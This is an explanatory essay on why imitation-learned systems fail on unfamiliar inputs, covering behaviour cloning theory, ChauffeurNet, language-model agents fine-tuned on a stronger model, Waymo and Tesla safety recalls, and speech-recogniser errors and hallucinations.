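In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed two remedies that roboticists already used. In the first, action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries it out without reacting to new observations until the sequence ends. This prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself, because disturbances die away during each sequence and the policy has fewer chances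 to amplify its own errors. A robot arm is stable in this way when its low-level controller holds it to a commanded position.

Noise injection handles the harder case, in which the system is stable only while the expert controls it. Engineers add small random disturbances while the expert acts, so the recordings show how the expert corrects them. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as the interactive methods. It resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, except that the expert makes the corrections.

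| Result | Main conditions | Growth of error with horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate per step, no help after a mistake | Up to quadratic |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Expert labels the policy's own situations, mistakes are recoverable | About linear |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss, expert among the candidates, shared parameters, fixed total reward | None |
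| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth and simple policy, narrow data | Exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continuous actions, with chunking in a stable system or noise in the demonstrations | Not exponential |

Driving seems to be one of the difficult cases. Steering is continuous, and a car pointed slightly off course gets further from its lane until someone corrects it. Driving therefore lacks the stability that action chunking needs, so the remaining option is to change the data.

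### Copying the action without the reason

Training on more situations won't necessarily fix causal confusion, the equivalent of shortcut learning for systems that act. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the problem in 2019.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an example from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, in which the network's inputs included the car's recent movements. In recordings of human driving, a car about to stop at a stop sign has usually begun to slow down. A network can therefore predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When such a network drives by itself, the recent movements are its own, so it never begins to slow down and never stops.

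Here extra information makes the policy worse, although it improves prediction on the recordings. The remedy was to delete the history of movements from half of the training examples, so that the network had to use other clues. Pomerleau had a smaller version of this problem in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network also had to predict this for the current image. The value rarely changes from one image to the next, so he set that input at random early in training to stop the network from copying it.

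Recordings show what a driver did but seldom why. The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving* quotes Bansal and Ogale as saying that the reason for an expert's behaviour is "critical to building a causal model of driving", and that even many demonstrations are therefore not enough.

### What ChauffeurNet added to imitation

The Waymo team had 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth. They also made the task easier than ALVINN's. Separate software identified the road, traffic lights and other vehicles and drew them on an overhead map, and the network only had to predict the car's path over the next two seconds. Pure imitation still wasn't enough. The network could follow lanes and stop at signs, but in simulation it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

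The researchers made three changes. First, they altered recorded drives by moving the car by up to half a metre, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to the original route. Second, they added penalties for overlapping with other vehicles or leaving the road. The human drivers in the recordings never crashed, so these penalties would have had little effect without the altered drives, some of which contain collisions. Third, they dropped the requirement to match the human in a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some related prediction tasks.

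They tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a curve, the purely imitative network never recovered. Adding the altered drives let it recover in half of the variations, and the versions that also put less weight on imitation recovered in all of them. With a parked car in the way, the last version collided in 10% of variations and the others in about half, though in some variations the car approached too fast for any driver to get round. The last version was not better behind a slow vehicle, where it twice tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

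The purely imitative network already included the fix for the stop-sign problem, so its failures here came mostly from unfamiliar positions. In a direct test for causal confusion across 20 scenarios, the final version behaved correctly both when the researchers included the stop sign and when they removed it.

On 10,000 recorded test examples, the purely imitative network predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did, although it drove much worse. Closeness to the expert was therefore a poor measure of skill. The improvement came partly from information missing from the demonstrations, namely that collisions and leaving the road are bad. The final network drove a real minivan on a test track, but the researchers said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. They thought situations such as merging might need reinforcement learning.

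### Language models that copy stronger ones

A language model is also a policy. It chooses the next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far, and its choice becomes part of that text. Developers often train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is behaviour cloning with the stronger model as the expert. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. Those models mostly answered single questions, but models now often work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, so their errors have more time to accumulate.

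In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied agents on seven office and programming tasks, such as auditing a payroll and managing a website. An agent's harness is the instructions, tools and surrounding code that determine what the model sees and can do. The researchers used an automatic search to adapt the harness to a small open model, Qwen3-Coder. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder on successful runs by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed with some of Qwen3-Coder's own.

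| Model | Success with original harness | Success with adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (the expert) | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder after imitating the expert | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder after corrections to its own runs | not tested | 79.7% |

Imitation helped with the original harness but lowered success on all seven tasks with the adapted one. Another small model, Gemma 4, also got worse on the one task the researchers tried, falling from 55.6% to 41.1%.

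Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the expert's style of planning without the ability to carry it out. After imitation training with the adapted harness, planning failures, such as omitting essential steps or repeating steps without progress, rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failed runs. In one payroll audit, the fine-tuned model worked out the right answer, then opened the same view of the file 29 times to check it and never submitted anything. The adapted harness had called for a single check, which suited how the model worked before fine-tuning.

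This explanation is probably incomplete. The percentages are shares of failed runs, and more runs failed after imitation. Multiplying them by the average failure rates suggests that planning failures rose from about 0.2% to 5% of all runs, which would account for roughly a third of the 15-point fall in success. Failures that the researchers attributed to missing knowledge fell slightly as a share of failures, from 46.2% to 44.5%, but by the same calculation rose from about 10% to 16% of all runs. A language model classified the failures, which adds some uncertainty. There is better evidence that the model learned something useful from the expert, since it used the harness's instructions for multi-step calculations in 76.1% of runs, up from 30.8%.

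The researchers' alternative is close to DAgger. They took the weaker model's own failed runs, found the single turn where each went wrong, and had the expert rewrite only that turn. This requires far fewer expert answers than DAgger, in which the expert responds to every situation the policy reaches, and about 400 corrected turns were enough for training. Planning failures stayed at 1.8% of failed runs. Average success rose by only 1.7 points, which is within chance variation between runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the corrections avoided the damage from imitation than that they improved skill. All of the fine-tuning was lightweight, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and heavier training on the expert's runs might have turned out differently.

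## What went wrong when driverless cars met unfamiliar situations?

ChauffeurNet drove one minivan on a test track. By November 2026, Waymo had about 4,500 cars that could drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Their failures leave an official record because American manufacturers must report any safety defect they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The law treats each report as a recall, even when the remedy is only a software update. Waymo filed at least five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026.

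The reports help to locate each failure. A driverless car has to recognise what is around it, predict what other road users will do, and rank its priorities when they conflict. When the software has low confidence, it can also send a question to a person in a remote office. An unfamiliar situation can cause an error at any of these points, but so can a badly designed update or a careless answer from that person. Waymo writes the reports itself, and they are short. In its filings on school buses, floods and the first freeway incursions, it left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so any diagnosis depends on its description of the defect and the chronology.

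### School buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop until the bus withdraws it. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its investigators thought similar earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

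Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. In the first case Waymo knew of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus while the stop arm was still out.

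On this account, the error began with a wrong prediction and became a problem because the software prioritised getting out of the way over staying put. Waymo's remedy reversed those priorities. The company installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, some weeks before it filed the recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, rejects this explanation in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He says many videos from the buses' cameras show cars that neither stopped nor visibly slowed, so those cars can't have been waiting for the bus and then changed course. He adds that a car has no reason to clear the way for a bus that won't move until its driver has shut the door and turned off the lights.

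Some of the incidents may also have had a second cause. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district in Texas had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's filing two weeks later attributed only 12 citations to the faulty prediction. The gap is at best weak evidence of a second cause, because some of the other incidents may not have led to a citation Waymo knew about.

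School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district counted five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the new software was in place. Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version, but that can't explain the violations in December and January. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs, but the filing describes only one, because the recall formally registered an update that Waymo had already installed.

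In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. The company later described a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data could help software recognise a bus's signals but would do little to stop it wrongly classifying the car as blocking the bus, so Waymo's engineers seem to have suspected a recognition problem as well. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed the test. The district's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January.

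### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of those violations in unusual detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

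1. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

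There was no crash. The immediate failure was human, since the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to an assistant, who answered it wrongly. But the software needed help with a bus that had flashing lights and extended stop arms in good daylight, which suggests that its recognition of the signals was weak too. It also allowed the car to proceed after a single wrong answer. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't explain why the assistant answered as they did.

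Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and illegal passing by human drivers is common in Austin. Cameras on the district's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district hired a camera company. Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). After the January violation, the company told an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. It also pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, but that rate covers all driving and is weak evidence of how its cars behave around school buses.

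Koopman concludes the opposite, that human drivers commit fewer violations per car. He estimates that Waymo had 200 cars in the area, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi that works all day meets many more buses than a commuter's car. Violations per bus encountered would be a better measure.

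His other comparison is harder to dismiss. About 98% of the drivers cited in the first school semester didn't receive another citation. Some of them probably met few buses afterwards, and one program driving 200 cars will accumulate citations faster than any person. Even so, a human driver can correct this fault after a single fine, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating it after engineers studied it and changed the software.

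On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the August change in prediction had been the only cause, reversing its effect should have ended the violations, so probably either the original diagnosis was incomplete or the remedy didn't do what Waymo intended. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents as part of the query.

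### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The car's software detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it said that on faster roads the vehicles tended to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. The cars recognized the situation well enough to identify the danger, but then made the wrong decision.

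A driverless car could estimate the risk of a flooded road perfectly and still make the wrong decision. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, F the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. Stopping is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p is greater than S/(F + S). If F is 50 times S, the car should stop whenever p is above about 2%. A program that treated the two harms as equal would carry on until p reached 50%, and training it on more pictures of floods would not change that threshold.

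Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its software decides this way, and the filing doesn't explain why the problem occurred only on faster roads. One guess that fits the description is that the designers set a higher threshold for stopping on those roads because the risk of a collision from behind is greater there.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This first remedy did not change the driving software. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required the company to submit an amended report.

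### Freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp and entered a planned work zone. Five more Waymo cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced measures to help its cars better detect and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

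In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to a failure to recognise the ramp signs. It was less definite about the Bay Area incidents, saying that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different fixes. If a car doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure, more examples of closures might help. If it recognises the closure but crosses the cones to avoid a truck, the engineers need to change how it weighs the two dangers. Perhaps some of the seven cars had one fault and some had the other.

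The June update dealt with both possibilities. It improved recognition of work zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a work zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

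The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, for example, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

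Also on 6 November, a Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars hold back the vehicles behind them, often to protect something on the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. A human driver can usually work out that slow police cars across a freeway mean nobody should pass. It is unclear from the available accounts whether Waymo's software failed to recognise the manoeuvre or treated the police cars as slow traffic.

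The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways.

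Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called the work-zone entries recurring. The DMV's description is more accurate, since Waymo's own filings list 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November. But we can't tell from these totals whether the June update reduced the rate of such errors without also knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

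On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and applied to 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company was still working on a final remedy at the end of the month.

The other recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. If the obstruction hid the officer from the car, the software may have dropped the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, whereas a person would normally remember it. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

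Koopman had already complained in June about quick fixes that didn't last. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning is responsible. In an end-to-end system, one large network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so there is no separate rule for school buses or cones that engineers can correct. They have to retrain the network, which may change how it behaves in other situations.

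Waymo hasn't fully described its system's design, so we can only speculate about the components. The filings refer separately to prediction and to ranking hazards, which might indicate separate components, but engineers could also use those words for the behaviour of a single network. Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

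Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. The system depended on a human driver to supervise it in all four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

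Fog and glare cause covariate shift (the inputs change but the right answers don't), but they can also remove information. If glare completely hides a pedestrian, a network can't find that pedestrian in the image, however much it has trained on similar images. The car then needs another sensor, or it needs to detect that its view is blocked and slow down. A crash in fog could come from unfamiliar images, from images that lack the necessary information, or from a driver who trusted the system and took over too late.

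### Which failures were out-of-distribution?

Waymo's recall filings provide only indirect evidence about whether the training data lacked examples of these situations, because they don't describe that data. The evidence includes how rare each situation was and whether the cars had handled it before.

| Incident | What probably failed | Case for calling it out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and priorities, perhaps also recognition | Weak |
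| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote assistant, after the software was unsure | Weak |
| San Antonio flood | Decision after detection | Partial |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Recognition of signs | Moderate |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Recognition, priorities or both | Unclear |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Recognition and avoidance | Unclear |
| Police traffic break | Unknown | Moderate |
| Officer directing traffic | Possibly memory of the instruction | Moderate |
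| Tesla in glare, fog or dust | Possibly vision, warning or supervision | Moderate |

If Waymo's explanation is even partly right, the autumn school-bus incidents are the clearest case against the out-of-distribution label. The buses looked the same before and after the August release, but the software had changed. An engineer would more naturally call the failure a regression, meaning an update that breaks something that used to work, than a distribution shift. Better testing before release might have caught it. One could still argue that there was a distribution shift inside the car, because the new predictions gave the part of the software that ranks priorities an unfamiliar input, frequent warnings that the car was blocking a bus.

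The flood was rare, and the software may have been trained on few examples of deep water on fast roads. But it did detect the danger, so the incident is poor evidence that it couldn't recognise unfamiliar things. If the training data had a gap, it was probably in how to respond once the danger was detected.

Phoenix is the best-supported example among Waymo's recalls, because the company admits that its cars didn't recognise the signs. Something about those closures, such as the placing of the signs, probably confused every car that came to them, since the occasional errors that networks make even on familiar objects would be unlikely to cause five failures in a single day. The traffic break and the hidden officer are also plausible examples, because both combine familiar things in an unusual way, but each is a single incident, and the traffic break has no published diagnosis.

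The autumn freeway incidents are harder to excuse as unfamiliar. Cones across a freeway lane are common, and Waymo had let its cars drive on freeways, so closures were within their operational design domain. The company also had records of 13 earlier entries and had written an update specifically for work zones. Either the autumn closures differed from those in spring in a way Waymo hasn't disclosed, or the update didn't fix the original fault.

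Familiar situations can also be dangerous. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Every learner driver hears about children running out between parked cars, and Waymo's engineers surely planned for it. The situation is hard because the car has so little time to stop, so the investigation will have to consider whether it was going too fast for a street full of children at drop-off time.

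## Why do speech recognisers fail on speech unlike their training data?

A speech recogniser's mistakes are easier to diagnose than a driverless car's, because researchers can compare the transcript with what the speaker said and change one feature of a recording at a time. On unfamiliar audio, a recogniser may get words wrong, leave them out, or write fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

### From sound to text

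A typical modern recogniser first converts a recording into a spectrogram, which lists how strong the sound is at each pitch in each fraction of a second. One part of a neural network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a more useful set of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Transcription to Reformulation*, give the usual formula for the probability of a transcript Y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_U, given the speech S. Without their extra terms for instructions and context, it is:

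P(Y | S) = P(y₁ | S) × P(y₂ | y₁, S) × … × P(y_U | y₁, …, y_{U−1}, S)

The decoder predicts each word from both the sound and the words already written, so in training it also learns which words tend to follow one another.

Older recognisers used Bayes' rule to combine a sound model, P(S | Y), with a language model, P(Y), making P(Y | S) proportional to P(S | Y) × P(Y). A single network doesn't calculate those two factors separately, but they help to explain its errors. Suppose a muffled sound fits "warfarin" ten times better than "warfare in", but "warfare in" is 100 times as common in the training transcripts. The recogniser will then give "warfare in" ten times the probability of "warfarin". Expectations about which words are likely usually help, and people also rely on them in a noisy room.

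When the audio contains no speech, nothing corrects these expectations. If the sound fits every transcript equally well, P(S | Y) cancels out and P(Y | S) equals P(Y), so the recogniser writes whatever text was most probable in advance. The right output is an empty transcript, but a recogniser will produce one reliably only if it has learned in training that noise without speech goes with no text.

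Speech recognisers can substitute learned text for sound. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested them on recordings from public test sets with names and numbers silenced, and some wrote the missing words anyway. Nobody could guess those words from the rest of the sentence, so these systems had probably memorised the test transcripts. Most of the 11 systems showed signs, on at least one of four checks, of tuning to public tests, so very low error rates on those tests are hard to trust.

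### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). For S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N spoken words, it is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please ring my sister before noon on Friday" and the transcript reads "please do ring my mister before noon Friday". The recogniser has inserted "do", substituted "mister" for "sister" and deleted "on". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5%.

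Substitutions and deletions can't outnumber the words spoken, but insertions can, so the word error rate can exceed 100%. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a real case in which a speaker said only "so Putin took the". The transcript contained those four words followed by 16 insertions, ending with "he could handle whatever we threw at him", which gives an error rate of 400%.

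Word error rate ignores how much an error matters. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, point out that "metrics" and "the mets" both have a 50% error rate as transcripts of "the metrics", though only the first keeps the meaning. Scores also depend on whether researchers remove fillers and repeated words before counting. On speech from people with language disorders, OpenAI's Whisper beat Amazon's recogniser when Mei and colleagues cleaned the text lightly, but lost when they cleaned it thoroughly. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

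### Human parity and Whisper

Tay and colleagues trace the claim of "human parity" to papers by Baidu researchers in 2016 and Microsoft researchers in 2017. Parity meant making roughly as few errors as human transcribers on particular collections of recordings, which did not mean that the systems could cope with every speaker. In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke reported that commercial recognisers made more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. Mei and colleagues later found a gap of 4.9 percentage points in the same direction after allowing for age, education, background noise and other factors.

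OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio with existing transcripts, instead of a smaller collection that people had transcribed carefully. The audio contained many accents, microphones and kinds of background noise, and Whisper did well on test collections it had not trained on. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), it was still the default open recogniser four years later. On short samples of 58 languages, its character error rate for the typical language was 7.5%. Developers also train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to them.

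### Seven recognisers and five distortions

In March 2026, Tay and colleagues published WildASR, a set of tests for recognisers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested seven systems, including Whisper, two Gemini models from Google and a transcription model from OpenAI. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the average error across systems and languages was 5.7%.

They then distorted clean recordings without changing the words. They added echo, simulated a microphone 4 to 16 metres away, applied telephone compression, inserted gaps of noise, and flattened the loudest parts of the signal, as happens when a microphone overloads. The table gives the English results. "Middle system" is the median of the seven.

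| Distortion | Conversation, average | Read speech, average | Read speech, middle system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Echo | 31.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Distant microphone | 26.0% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| Landline compression | 20.5% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Mobile compression | 22.9% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Noise gaps | 87.6% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Overloaded microphone | 30.6% | 15.6% | 8.5% |

On read speech, the averages exaggerate how badly most systems did. With a distant microphone, Deepgram's Nova 2 had an error rate of 71.0%, while no other system exceeded 8.9%. Landline compression raised the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio from 5.8% to 48.3% and barely affected the others. Mobile compression did more damage than landline compression to conversational speech on average, but it raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate on read speech only to 8.8%. This unevenness suggests that some training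 sets lacked particular sounds, although companies rarely disclose enough about their data for outsiders to check.

Noise gaps did by far the most damage to recognition of conversation. The researchers inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between fragments of speech, adding at most two seconds of noise to a recording. Yet the English error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation, compared with a rise from 4.1% to 6.7% on read speech.

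Tay and colleagues say only that conversation is more variable, but their figures for other languages suggest that the systems invented text. With noise gaps, error on conversation reached 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean. Since substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, the systems must have inserted at least 38 characters for every 100 spoken in Japanese, and at least 40 in Korean. One likely reason is that conversation is full of hesitations and unfinished phrases, after which many continuations are plausible. Read sentences are complete and grammatical, so the decoder can more easily predict what follows a gap from the words before it.

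A few runaway transcripts could also account for much of the rise. If clips average 20 words and one in every 100 sets off a loop of 1,000 repeated words, the error rate for the whole set goes up by 50 percentage points. Conversation alone isn't enough to cause the problem, because the error rate on Chinese conversation rose only from 14.6% to 24.9%.

### Children, older speakers and accents

WildASR also tests groups of speakers in English and Chinese. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven systems.

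| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| With accents | 2.2% to 6.8% | 7.5% to 62.5% |
| Children | 18.2% to 29.4% | 23.4% to 65.1% |
| Older adults | 0.2% to 2.9% | 18.6% to 52.6% |

The English and Chinese results aren't directly comparable, because an "older" English speaker was anyone aged 50 or over, while the Chinese recordings came from a collection of conversations with very old people. The English results therefore don't show that recognisers work well for elderly speakers.

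Children's speech was difficult for every system in both languages. To test whether the voices or the words were the problem, the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the children's English transcripts in a childlike voice. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real children. The words were the same, so the difficulty lay in how children speak, including their hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, which is an example of covariate shift.

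Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error on all three Chinese groups. Its error on regional accents was 7.5%, compared with 37.9% for the next best system. Tay and colleagues think it probably had broader Chinese training data, which seems likely for a model from a Chinese company.

*PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested the effect of training data more directly, with recordings of people discussing research papers in Australian, Indian and Chinese accents. The medium-sized Whisper model started with an error of 13.5%. Further training on a large collection of accented English raised this to 15.8%, but training on a few hours of the research discussions then cut it to 4.5%. Matching the subject and style of speech seems to have helped more than a wide range of accents. However, each accent had only one speaker, who appeared in both the training and test recordings, so the model may also have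 adapted to the speakers' voices.

Jin and colleagues also played the recordings 1.5 times faster, which raised the error rate of CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, from 5.1% to 25.6% on the Australian speaker. The 5.1% is probably too low, because they had made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output.

### Short and cut-off speech

Voice assistants often receive incomplete audio because a connection drops or the software decides too early that the user has finished. Tay and colleagues simulated this by cutting recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word. Only the words still in the audio counted as correct. Six of the seven systems had English error rates between 10.6% and 15.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had 38.1%. On Japanese, Qwen2-Audio reached 224.4%, so most of its errors must have been insertions. If the audio contains only "delete" but the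 transcript reads "delete all", the assistant could do real damage.

Complete utterances of fewer than six words were harder still in English, with error rates from 38.7% to 73.9%. These rates are high partly because one wrong word in a two-word reply counts as a 50% error. But some outputs were unrelated to the audio. One system's output for a recording of "Yeah" was an apology that it could not listen to audio files. Tay and colleagues suggest that short clips give the decoder little sound to work with, and that many developers remove such clips from their training data.

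Human annotators who transcribed WildASR samples had an average error of 4.7%, so the speech was generally intelligible. Other researchers can't yet repeat all of these tests because, for licensing reasons, Boson AI's *WildASR* release includes the distorted and accented speech but not the recordings of children and older speakers or the short and cut-off recordings.

### Sentences nobody spoke

In transcription, a hallucination is fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023 and looked for hallucinations in the transcripts. The speakers were Americans who described pictures or retold stories such as Cinderella. Some had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke.

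Whisper hallucinated on 1.4% of the recordings. It often transcribed the real words accurately and then added invented text. After a speaker explained that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". After another speaker's account of Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, because they contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, false details about people, or messages such as invented web addresses. The true hallucination rate was probably higher, because the researchers searched for text that changed between two runs and so missed any hallucination that came out the same both times.

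Transcripts contained hallucinations for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were a cause, since on average 41% of an aphasia recording contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, the share without speech differed only slightly between recordings that led to hallucinations and the rest. Among speakers with aphasia, it was 42.4% and 40.6% respectively.

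Mei and colleagues compared Whisper with recognisers from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI, again on recordings of people with and without aphasia. All six had higher error rates for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average error rate was 7% for the control group, 11.7% for people with the mildest type of aphasia and 30.5% for those with the most severe. Whisper ranked third on the mildest type and last on the most severe. They published the audit in 2026 but collected the transcripts in October 2023, and the companies have since updated or replaced the products.

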